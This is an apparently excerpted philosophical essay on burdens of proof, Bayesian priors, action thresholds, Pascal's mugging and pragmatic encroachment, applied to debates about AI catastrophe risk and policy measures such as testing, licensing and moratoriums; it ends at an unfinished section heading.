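Aijaz and colleagues explain this by expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a man wants to clean his gutters but doesn't know whether his ladder is safe. Cleaning the gutters is worth 1 unit, a fall is worth −100 and staying on the ground is worth 0 (the numbers are invented). If he thinks the ladder is as likely to be bad as safe, climbing has an expected utility of 0.5 − 50, or −49.5, so he should stay down even though the evidence favours neither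 answer. Aijaz and colleagues call this an expected utility imbalance. It arises because he would gain little from climbing a safe ladder and lose a lot by climbing a bad one. How confident he has to be that the ladder is safe before he climbs depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss.

In Aijaz and colleagues' other example, a driver who is late for an appointment comes to an unexpected fork in the road. A wrong turn to the left would be as bad as a wrong turn to the right, so turning left and turning right require equally strong evidence. The standards are even although the driver has to act. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that attitudinal burdens are uneven only where there is an expected utility imbalance, which excludes pure inquiry and some practical decisions.

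A hospital choosing between two AI systems for reading X-rays is at a fork if the systems cost the same and a wrong choice would do equal harm either way. A company deciding whether to release a model that might help people build weapons looks more like the man with the ladder. But unequal harms don't always favour holding back. Aijaz and colleagues also mention an airline passenger who isn't sure whether she wants the in-flight entertainment, and who should take the headphones just in case. Using software that warns nurses about possible infections might be like taking the headphones if checking a false alarm took a minute and a missed infection could kill someone. The company deciding whether to release its model also has to count what patients or customers would lose if it wrongly held the model back.

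Aijaz and colleagues write that anybody who takes the ladder to be safe has a burden, while anybody who takes it to be unsafe has none. That seems too generous if "takes" means "believes". A man who believed without evidence that the ladder was about to collapse would be right to stay on the ground, but would have no good reason for his belief. Elsewhere they say that he can remain agnostic. The uneven standard therefore makes most sense for relying on the ladder, not for forming an opinion about it.

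They also describe a variant in which an insurer forbids him to climb the ladder until it passes a particular test. He might reasonably believe the ladder is safe and still have to stay off it. A licensing law could put an AI developer in the same position, and the developer's sincere and well-founded confidence in its model wouldn't show that the law was mistaken.

Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988) gives a similar case in which a man, Larry, picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. It makes sense for him to presume that it is loaded and handle it accordingly. But he learns nothing about the gun by presuming this, and the presumption wouldn't help him bet on whether it is loaded.

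Dare and Kingsbury think that people overestimate how common uneven burdens of proof are because they take law and formal debate as their models. Both have aims other than truth. A New Zealand judge dismissed a marijuana possession charge because the police search was unreasonable, even though the police had found the drug in the defendant's pocket. The dismissal did not require anyone to believe that the pocket was empty. In a debating competition, even a weak argument stands until the other team rebuts it, whereas in an inquiry a mistake undermines an argument whether or not anyone notices it. A speaker can therefore win a public debate about AI risk because the other side missed an error in the speaker's argument.

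### Arguments that only change a credence

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, by the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006), uses probability theory to judge arguments. On their account, an argument's strength depends on the listener's prior credence in the conclusion and on how much more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. They compare "this drug is toxic, because a test showed toxic effects" with "this drug isn't toxic, because a test showed none". Textbooks call the second an argument from ignorance and usually class it as a fallacy. Hahn and Oaksford think it can be a good argument if the test would probably have revealed any toxicity.

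The same reasoning applies to tests of AI models. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 models, half of which have some dangerous ability. The test detects the ability in 70 of the 100 dangerous models and clears 95 of the 100 harmless ones. Of the 75 models that fail, 70 are dangerous, so a model that fails is 93% likely to be dangerous. Of the 125 that pass, 95 are harmless, so a model that passes is only 76% likely to be harmless. A pass is weaker evidence than a fail because the test misses 30 dangerous models, not because the laboratory applied a stricter standard to safety. If the test caught 95 of the 100 dangerous models, a pass and a fail would be equally informative, at 95% each.

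Yudkowsky and Soares distrust friendly conversation with an AI because, in effect, they think it is a test with very low sensitivity, one that would rarely detect a dangerous AI. Barnett and colleagues in effect estimate its sensitivity to be higher. Both sides can make their case without a special burden of proof.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* reports that Hahn and Oaksford criticised theorists in 2007 for a "hasty transference" of the burden of proof from law to everyday argument. A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a verdict, but people in an ordinary discussion may only be adjusting their credences. Someone whose credence in an AI catastrophe rises from 5% to 8% after reading a book may have responded to its arguments exactly as she should, even though no standard of proof applies to that change.

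Aijaz and colleagues say they could accept this. They could also agree with Hahn and Oaksford that attitudinal burdens are worth discussing only where some degree of conviction would be enough to justify an action. Inquiry would then have even standards in the thin sense that neither side had a threshold to meet.

Walton and Macagno reply to Hahn and Oaksford that the distinction between global and local burdens applies to everyday arguments as well as to trials. The two pairs may be addressing different questions, since Walton and Macagno mostly describe what each party has to argue for in a discussion, while Hahn and Oaksford describe how much the arguments should change a listener's beliefs.

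### Extraordinary claims and low priors

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the investor Marc Andreessen has made this kind of demand of people who warn about AI. The maxim seems sensible in pure inquiry too, so it looks like a counterexample to the idea that inquiry has even standards.

Thorstad's reading of the maxim, on which an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior, suggests a reply. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

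posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose two people each require 90% credence, or odds of 9 to 1, before they believe that AI will cause a catastrophe. One starts at 50%, or even odds, so she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The other starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, so he needs a ratio of 9 × 99, or 891. Both apply the same standard, but the person with the lower prior needs much stronger evidence to reach it.

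The calculation works the same way for the claim that there won't be a catastrophe. Someone who is 99% confident of catastrophe would need evidence 891 times as likely without a catastrophe as with one to become 90% confident that there won't be one.

A ratio of 891 is also easier to reach than it looks, because the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Three such pieces, each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, give a ratio of 1,000. Three results from one faulty test may be worth little more than one, because they are not independent.

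A very low prior is sometimes clearly justified. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) gives the example of a claim that energy isn't conserved when protons collide, for which physicists would want extremely strong evidence. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) connects Sagan's maxim with such priors, which rest on a large amount of earlier data. Nobody has comparable data about AI systems far more capable than people.

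*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016), which calls the maxim "dangerously poorly-defined", shows how far a record without exceptions can lower the probability of one. In a simple calculation, after n ordinary events and no exceptions, the probability that the next event is an exception is 1/(n + 2), which shrinks as the record grows but never reaches zero. If we count each of the roughly seventy years of AI research as an ordinary event, the probability of a catastrophe in the next year is about 1.4%. If we instead count every AI program ever released, the probability for the next program is tiny. Neither figure helps much in this dispute, because both assume that future systems will be like past ones, and people who expect a catastrophe usually expect it from very different systems.

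The prior for an AI catastrophe is in dispute. Someone who compares advanced AI with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, will start with a low prior, while someone who compares it with the arrival of humans among less intelligent animals will start with a much higher one. Anyone who calls a claim about AI extraordinary should be ready to give reasons for a low prior, as Thorstad does for the singularity hypothesis.

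*Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), which regards the maxim as essentially a paraphrase of Bayes' theorem, warns that saying other people's prior is too low is different from saying the claim is almost certain. A person who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% rather than 0.1% still thinks it probably won't happen. If she accepted a prior of 0.1%, she would need a likelihood ratio of about 53 to reach 5%, but 8,991 to reach 90%. A critic who asks her for the evidence needed to reach 90% has misunderstood her claim.

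### Why one side may have to argue first

Even people who care only about the truth can't examine every claim or look everywhere for evidence. Aijaz and colleagues argue that such people should therefore divide the work of arguing, and that the division will often be uneven. When a stranger says his name is Chris, demanding proof would waste everyone's time, so anyone who doubts him should explain why. When someone says the Crimean War was faked, it is more efficient to ask for her reasons than to start refuting her, especially since she can dismiss any document as another fake.

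Inquiry also takes less effort when whoever already has the evidence produces it. Tax authorities ask taxpayers to document their own income, and Dare and Kingsbury accept this as one of the few cases where an uneven burden helps people find the truth. A company with an unreleased AI model is in much the same position as the taxpayer. Researchers can reasonably ask it for its test results without assuming that the model is dangerous.

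Aijaz and colleagues agree with Dare and Kingsbury about attitudinal burdens, and think the many theorists who find uneven burdens everywhere are talking about dialectical ones. Their remaining disagreement with Dare and Kingsbury is partly about wording. Dare and Kingsbury say the proponent of a new theory has an equal burden that is harder to meet, while Aijaz and colleagues count being harder to meet as one of the things that makes a dialectical burden heavier.

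It isn't obvious which side should do more of the arguing about AI. Many people find the claim that AI could cause human extinction outrageous, so they will want a reason before they spend time on it. Among the researchers who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, someone who says there is nothing to worry about may be the one who has to explain why. Aijaz and colleagues add that when people openly disagree and want to reach a common view, anyone who advances a position has to defend it if asked. A person who makes an outrageous claim doesn't have to prove it before her critics owe her a reply. It may be enough for her to explain that she got her information from an expert.

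Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, is more pessimistic about assigning burdens. He considers rules that assign them by a claim's form, how strongly people believe it, or its consequences, and concludes that none of these rules helps to resolve philosophical disputes. Philosophers rarely have to act on their answers, so it isn't surprising that consequences fail to settle who must argue for what. His conclusion about degree of belief is more awkward for Aijaz and colleagues, who ask more of people who make improbable claims. They can reply that they regard dialectical burdens outside institutions such as courts as rules of thumb, like answering a question when asked, and that a rule of thumb can be useful despite exceptions.

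A critic can therefore fairly ask someone who predicts an AI catastrophe for her arguments. If she offers none, that may be evidence against the prediction, because she would be more likely to have a good argument if the prediction were true. But the evidence is weak, since other people may have better arguments and a danger can exist before anyone can make a good case for it. If the critic's credence in catastrophe was 30% before he asked, it might now be 28%, which is still far from 90% credence that AI is safe. If he wants to claim that AI is safe, he needs evidence of his own and has to produce it when asked.

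## How the costs of error set the evidence needed to act

The action threshold for any precaution is the credence in danger above which the precaution is worth taking. A short formula calculates this threshold from an imbalance in expected utility, like the one facing the man with the untested ladder.

Let p be someone's credence that a danger is real, and L the loss if it is real and nobody takes precautions. A precaution costs c whether or not the danger is real, and it averts a share e of the loss, so e = 0.1 means that it prevents a tenth of the harm (or makes the whole harm a tenth less likely). Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is c + p(1 − e)L. The precaution is worth taking when c + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

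p > c / (eL)

Suppose L is 1,000 units and an official's credence in the danger is 5%. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) External testing of new AI models costs 1 unit and averts a tenth of the loss, so its threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. A long moratorium on training costs 100 units and averts half the loss, so its threshold is 100 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 20%. With the same 5% credence, the official should support testing, which averts an expected 5 units of loss at a cost of 1, and oppose the moratorium, which averts an expected 25 at a cost of 100.

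A measure that clears its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another measure may be better still. Suppose the official can also choose licensing, which costs 10 and averts 40% of the loss. Its threshold is 2.5%, higher than that for testing, but at a credence of 5% licensing is the better choice, with an expected net gain of 10 units against 4 for testing. If her credence rose to 25%, the moratorium would clear its threshold and bring an expected net gain of 25, but licensing would bring 90. The moratorium costs 90 units more than licensing and averts only another tenth of the loss, so it is better than licensing only above a credence of 90%. A campaigner who shows that a moratorium beats doing nothing may therefore need much more evidence to show that it beats the alternatives.

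Because the formula weighs outcomes by their average, a government especially averse to the very worst outcomes should act at a lower credence than the formula implies. The formula also ignores who bears the losses and who benefits, and whether to wait for more evidence. The share e could even be negative, since a moratorium might move training to less careful developers and make a catastrophe more likely. A higher credence in danger would then count against the moratorium.

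### An estimate in dollars

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, does a similar calculation with money. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they make safety policy, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones then accounts for how well the spending works. In his main case, he assumes that AI brings a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, that half of that risk is avoidable, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year, even if the lives of future generations count for nothing.

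In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero when the effectiveness of the spending multiplied by the value of the lives at risk is below 1. In the main case, the product is 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3. The break-even risk is therefore about a third of 1%, which is this model's counterpart of the action threshold. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0 and 2% along with the other assumptions. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs.

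The weak point in Jones's argument is how well safety spending would work. He lets the share of avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove range from 0 to 99%, and that range seems hard to narrow much at present. He also assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks only how much to spend on making it safer, so his result doesn't show that a moratorium would be worthwhile.

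### "Big bang, low bar"

If L grows and nothing else changes, the threshold falls. The philosopher Price (2023) offers the title *Big Bang, Low Bar* as a slogan for this principle: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He wants the slogan to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

Price was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial in which the editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, and called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives". In an earlier reply, *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) wrote that "the proper bar for excluding these risks is very high" and that nobody had reached it, least of all the editors of *Nature* in private. Price objects that the editors dismissed the concerns of leading researchers, such as the computer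 scientist Stuart Russell, without the expertise or certainty that doing so requires. He says he isn't taking a side on whether the warnings are correct.

His main comparison is with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Elastic seals called O-rings had failed after a freezing night. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of such a failure six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. In an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that NASA's management claimed to aim for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers he surveyed put it at about 1 in 100 launches.

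Suppose that losing the shuttle was 1,000 times as bad as postponing the launch, and that waiting for a warm day would have removed the danger. Waiting was then justified if the probability of losing the shuttle was above 0.1%. The engineers' estimate was ten times higher than this threshold, and the managers' was a hundred times lower. Both estimates were for launches in general, and the risk on that cold morning was presumably higher. A manager who sincerely believed the figure of 1 in 100,000 could have accepted Price's principle and launched anyway. If so, his mistake was mainly about the probability, and reminding him that a small risk can justify waiting wouldn't have corrected it.

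Price mentions several differences between the two cases himself. The engineers had designed the part they expected to fail, and NASA had procedures for hearing them, whereas researchers who warn about AI are talking about systems nobody has built, and no institution yet has the job of assessing their advice. The potential loss is also far larger, with eight billion people at risk instead of seven. Another difference is that NASA only needed to wait for better weather, while nobody knows how long a pause in AI development would have to last or whether it would work.

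### Investigating, believing or restricting

Price infers from a low bar for taking a risk seriously that the bar for setting it aside is "exceedingly high". For a single measure, the second bar follows arithmetically from the first. If external testing is worthwhile whenever the credence in danger is above 1%, anyone who wants to skip it must be at least 99% confident that the danger isn't real. But "taking seriously" can mean investigating a risk, believing in it or restricting something because of it, and each needs a different amount of evidence.

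Price's principle works best for investigation, which usually takes few resources. He asks whether people who dismiss the risk have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. That chance can matter more than their estimate. Suppose an expert calculates that the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that her reasoning is faulty, in which case the risk is 5%. Her overall figure should be about 0.05%, roughly 500 times what she calculated.

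The principle gives no reason to believe that a catastrophe will happen, since the size of a possible loss is not evidence that it will occur. If the editors of *Nature* had written that a catastrophe was very unlikely but that research on it should continue, Price would have had little to object to. But they wrote that people should stop talking about it, which is a recommendation about what to do.

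Restrictions vary so much in cost that no single standard of evidence suits them all. An opponent of the moratorium in the example needs to be only 80% confident that there is no danger. He may still be quite worried about AI, and he hasn't overlooked anything about risk management.

Talking about a risk has downsides too. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic and a war involving a nuclear power were plainly urgent. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports a similar complaint by academic ethicists. According to the *Nature* editorial, as Price quotes it, the image of an all-powerful AI also helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Price takes this as an attack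 on the researchers' motives, but it is also a claim that the discussion does harm. If the claim is true, the discussion needs more evidence to justify it than it seems to. Price replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and that good regulation has to deal with both. That seems right, but neither side estimates how much attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* also moves directly from taking a risk seriously to calling for restrictions. It argues that if industry leaders think current systems or their immediate successors "might wipe us all out", they should shut down their data centres at once. But "might" could mean a probability of 1% or 50%, and a shutdown would be among the most expensive precautions available.

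### What a delay would cost

Price could reply that extinction is far worse than a loss of 1,000 units. If L is a million units and c, the loss from the moratorium, stays at 100, the moratorium's threshold falls from 20% to 0.02%, and the losses from even long moratoriums look small by comparison. But c may rise too, because an AI powerful enough to kill everyone might also be powerful enough to cure diseases and make people enormously richer, and a moratorium would delay those benefits.

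Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how great a risk of extinction would be worth taking for such benefits. They compare an economy that stays under human control and grows by 1.75% a year with one that AI takes over. If the AI has the right goals, growth might be 30% a year, and if it doesn't, everyone dies immediately. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest tolerable risk depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

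| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | about 45% |
| 1.5 | about 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

(The paper's text gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, apparently because someone added a percent sign to the fraction 0.0028.) When risk aversion is 1 or less, wellbeing grows without limit as consumption rises, so a vast fortune can make up for a large chance of death. Above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so even a vast fortune can't. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals behave, but they admit that applying such estimates to the survival of humanity is untested. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could therefore disagree about building the AI only because their risk aversion differs.

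These figures count only consumption, so they leave out some of what people would gain from AI. Jones reports that in his earlier work, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. But the figures also compare AI taking over with never letting it take over. A moratorium of a few years would only postpone the benefits, so people would lose much less.

Delay can also bring risks. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious dangers but too poor to spend enough on preventing them. If so, faster economic growth might be safer, because it would shorten the dangerous period. Anyone who proposes a moratorium has to count the extra years of exposure to other threats among its harms.

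Price suggests that the tolerable risk is far below 0.28%. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten our species. A risk of 0.28% is 28,000 times higher. But airlines achieved their rate at a price that passengers will pay, and we can't infer from it what risk would be worth running for the benefits of AI, or whether anyone could get the risk that low.

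### Pascal's mugging

If a bigger possible loss always lowers the evidence needed to act, someone could justify almost any precaution by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. *Pascal's Mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents it as a dialogue in which a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. Pascal doubts the promise, but he thinks that 2,000 days of happy life are twice as good as 1,000, and so on without limit, so the mugger only has to name a reward big enough to outweigh the doubt. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals to the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action could affect the long-term future of humanity.

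Pascal could refuse to pay on several grounds. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on Numbers* that his credence might fall as the promised reward grows. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres, and a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. If his credence falls as fast as the reward rises, bigger promises give him no more reason to pay. Pascal could also limit how good or bad any outcome can be, as Growiec and Prettner do when they set risk aversion above 1. Or he could notice that, at such tiny probabilities, some other stranger is about as likely to reward him for keeping the wallet.

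Price thinks the objection is reasonable but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes several. Bengio has put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put it at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are opinions and could be badly wrong. But a sceptic who gives an estimate of 10% only a 1% chance of being right still has a credence of at least 0.1% in catastrophe, which is far higher than Pascal's credence in the mugger.

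Precautions can be justified even if the possible loss is limited. Jones counts only people already alive, values their lives at the figure agencies use in road safety, and finds that large spending can be worthwhile at a risk of 1%. At 0.1%, the worthwhile spending in his main case is zero. His argument is therefore not a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough loss justifies action however small its probability.

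However, e can be tiny even when the chance of catastrophe is not. The chance of an AI catastrophe might be 10% and the chance that one person's donation prevents it one in a billion. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, compares such cases to voting, which most people don't regard as a mugging although one vote rarely decides an election. The comparison is fair when it is clear how small contributions add up, but less convincing for a measure that might just conceivably help. If the only argument for a measure is that the stakes are enormous and we can't be sure it won't work, the argument is a mugging even if AI is very dangerous. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities, which seems good advice for anyone whose calculation depends on a number like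 one in a billion.

### When nobody can defend a single probability

The sceptic may object that all these percentages are made up. Price replies that the engineers at Thiokol had no large trials to rely on either, and that risk managers often have to extract rough probabilities from expert judgement. He is right that they can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is itself an option, but they can choose without settling on a single probability.

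*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets out an alternative to a single probability. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the evidence guarantees a star on only one of the six sides, so the Belief in a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much you don't know.

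Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. He splits each judgement into three values that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the certainty that it will happen divided by the sum of the two certainties. The sceptics' values might be 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, which gives 0.1%. The concerned group's might be 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998, which gives 25%. The groups would then agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, but disagree on the evidence against one. Lohn doesn't claim that they really think this, and their arguments suggest that they also disagree about the evidence in favour. He recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as for a probability.

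These are good questions, but the answers don't tell a government what to do. Lohn says high Plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy. It shouldn't do so alone, because Plausibility is high whenever evidence against a danger is missing, and sometimes that evidence is missing because nobody has looked for it. The results also depend on the rule used to combine experts' judgments. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and assign the rest of their certainty to no catastrophe. One standard rule gives a combined Belief and Plausibility of 4.2% each. Another treats the experts' conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that such differences are an important shortcoming.

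Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when someone's credence is a range. Suppose the official can say only that the danger is between 0.1% and 25% likely, and must choose one of the measures from the earlier example. In the table, "regret" is how much worse an option does than the best option at the same credence.

| Option | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 25% | Largest regret |
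|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 1 | 250 | 90 |
| External testing | 1.9 | 226 | 66 |
| Licensing | 10.6 | 160 | 9.6 |
| Long moratorium | 100.5 | 225 | 99.5 |

Under the most cautious rule, often called maximin, she picks the option whose worst expected result is least bad, which is licensing at 160. Under minimax regret, she picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again licensing. A more permissive rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best at some credence in the range. Doing nothing is best below 1%, testing between 1% and 3%, and licensing from 3% to the top of the range, so she may choose any of these. The moratorium is never best within the range, and none of the three rules permits it.

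Maximin depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the official decides that she can't rule out anything from 0 to 100%, maximin selects the moratorium, while minimax regret still selects licensing. Someone who gets one very alarming estimate included in the range can therefore change the decision, much as Pascal's mugger does by naming a bigger reward. Maximin doesn't always favour precautions. If every measure might fail completely, the worst case for each is the full danger plus the cost of the measure, so maximin selects doing nothing. People who reason from the worst case about AI need to say whether they are equally pessimistic about their own proposals.

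*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies worst-case reasoning to proposals for slowing AI development. A regulator might promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for ending any delay. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, which nobody knows. The promises have to hold even at the lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out, so it can't honestly make both without evidence for some minimum level of productivity. Stronger evidence about productivity also makes the policy less burdensome.

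The same paper cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk each leading company may create at, say, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that used its full allowance every month would create a risk of about 11% a year, far above anything Price would accept. Applying the cap also requires a numerical estimate of each company's risk. If the assessors could say only that a company's monthly risk was between 0.1% and 5%, the rule would have to specify which end of the range counted.

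## Whether high stakes change what counts as knowing

In the calculations above, raising the stakes changed what an official should do but not her credence in the danger. Supporters of pragmatic encroachment think the stakes can also change whether she knows something. Purists deny this because they think knowledge depends only on truth-related factors, such as evidence. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, describes purism as the orthodox view but adds that many epistemologists have abandoned it in recent years. If encroachment is true, a person who says "We don't know that this system is safe" may be commenting partly on how bad a failure would be, as well as on the evidence.

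### Banks and trains

The philosopher Keith DeRose published the best-known cases in 1992. He and his wife want to deposit their pay on a Friday, but the queues at the bank are long. He suggests coming back the next day and says he knows the bank will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In a second version, they have written a large and important cheque, which will bounce unless the money is in their account by Monday. His wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours. He is as confident as before that the bank will be open, but he admits that he doesn't know it and says he had better go in and check. Both remarks seem right, although he relies on the same memory each time.

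DeRose's own explanation is contextualism, a view about the word "know". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*, contextualists think the standard a person must meet for "she knows" to be true varies with the conversation in which someone says it. "Tall" works similarly, since "he is tall" can be true of a boy in a conversation about his class but false in one about basketball players. Encroachment is the view that knowledge itself can depend on the stakes, so a person can lose knowledge when the stakes rise, even if nobody is talking about her.

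In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) describe a holidaymaker waiting in Boston for a train to Providence. He idly asks a stranger whether it makes the small stops on the way, such as Foxboro, and the stranger says it does, because the ticket office told him so. The holidaymaker seems to know that the train stops in Foxboro. A commuter whose career depends on getting to Foxboro as soon as possible overhears the same remark. She should go and check, and she doesn't seem to know that the train stops there. Yet she has the same evidence as the holidaymaker, and how much she has to lose doesn't affect how likely the train is to stop.

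### An argument from knowing to acting

Fantl and McGrath admit that intuitions about such cases are too weak to refute purism. They rely instead on an argument about anyone who has to choose between options, where p is some claim and A is one of the options:

1. She knows that p.
2. She knows that if p is true, A is the best thing she can do, given all her goals.
3. Therefore, she knows that A is the best thing she can do.
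4. Therefore, it is rational for her to do A.

The step to line 3 only combines two things the commuter is assumed to know. The step to line 4 depends on the principle that if you know an option is best, it is rational to take it. The commuter plainly knows that if the train stops in Foxboro, boarding straight away is better than spending a few minutes checking. If she also knew that the train stops there, it would be rational for her to board without checking. Since it isn't, Fantl and McGrath conclude that she doesn't know that the train stops there.

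They then strengthen the argument by requiring only that A be the rational preference given p, not that the person know A is best if p is true. A card player may have good reason to prefer playing his ace if somebody leads diamonds, even if he isn't sure it is the best card. Once he knows that diamonds have been led, he should play it. They also extend the conclusion from knowledge to justification, by which they mean having good enough evidence to know. If two people have the same evidence and preferences, but one knows that p while the other is justified in believing it without knowing it, the same choices are rational for both. The conclusion about the person who knows therefore applies to the other as well. The resulting principle is that a person is justified in believing p only if she should rank her options in the same way as she would if p were given.

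This principle is narrower than the claim that stakes affect knowledge. In one of Fantl and McGrath's examples, someone threatens you with great pain if you go on believing that George W. Bush is president. You have every reason to try to get rid of the belief, but you are still justified in holding it, because you would want to get rid of it just as much given that he is president. Similarly, an engineer who would lose her job for concluding that a model is unsafe has a motive to avoid that conclusion, but the threat doesn't affect whether her evidence justifies it.

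Jason Stanley defended another version of encroachment in his 2005 book *Knowledge and Practical Interests*. He thinks that "know" has the same meaning in every conversation, but that whether a person knows something depends partly on her own practical situation, including parts she is unaware of. In one of his cases, a couple don't realize they have a large bill coming due. He thinks they don't know that the bank will be open on Saturday, although they would say they do. On this view, a developer unaware that its customers were using its model to run a power grid might lack knowledge it would have had if they were using the model to suggest recipes.

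### Believing as a habit of reasoning

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, start from a puzzle about how encroachment could work. Most philosophers think a person's credence should depend only on her evidence. If the stakes don't change what her credence should be, it is hard to see how they could change what she may believe.

In Ross and Schroeder's example, Hannah has told Sarah that the sandwich on the right of the fridge is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. When a friend without allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah seems to know which sandwich to give her. When Sarah's nephew visits, she should give him the third sandwich, which is tuna, because eating peanuts could kill him. She no longer seems to know which of the other two is which, though her credence that the one on the right is almond butter might be 99% in both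 cases.

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Dorit Ganson, solve the puzzle by treating belief as a credence above a threshold that depends on the stakes. On this view, you believe something when you are confident enough in it that acting as if it were true is rational. Sarah's credence is high enough for belief when her friend asks, but too low when her nephew asks.

Ross and Schroeder think instead that believing a claim involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in one's reasoning, which people can override. They imagine a man called Renzo choosing between two trains to get to a video shop before it closes. The cheaper train has an even chance of not stopping near the shop, in which case he will have to pay a fine. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. Including this chance would double the number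 of outcomes he has to consider and raise the expected cost of the cheaper train from $4.50 to $4.5002. He sensibly ignores it, as people must ignore countless similar possibilities in order to reach a decision.

When ignoring a possibility could be disastrous, as it could be for Sarah's nephew, people start to consider it again. Treating the claim as true would then be irrational, so a person wouldn't be justified in actively believing it and wouldn't know it. Ross and Schroeder can therefore explain encroachment without assuming that the stakes affect anyone's credence.

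They also argue that their account better explains what it is to be wrong. If you believe a false claim, you are wrong about it. But if you only had a credence of 99% in it, you could fairly say that you had never ruled out the other 1%. After an accident, an evaluator who had given an AI model a 99% chance of being safe could say this, but a colleague who had believed it was safe could not. Wimmer (2021) disputes the account's central claim and thinks people can believe something without being disposed to reason from it.

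### How purists explain the same cases

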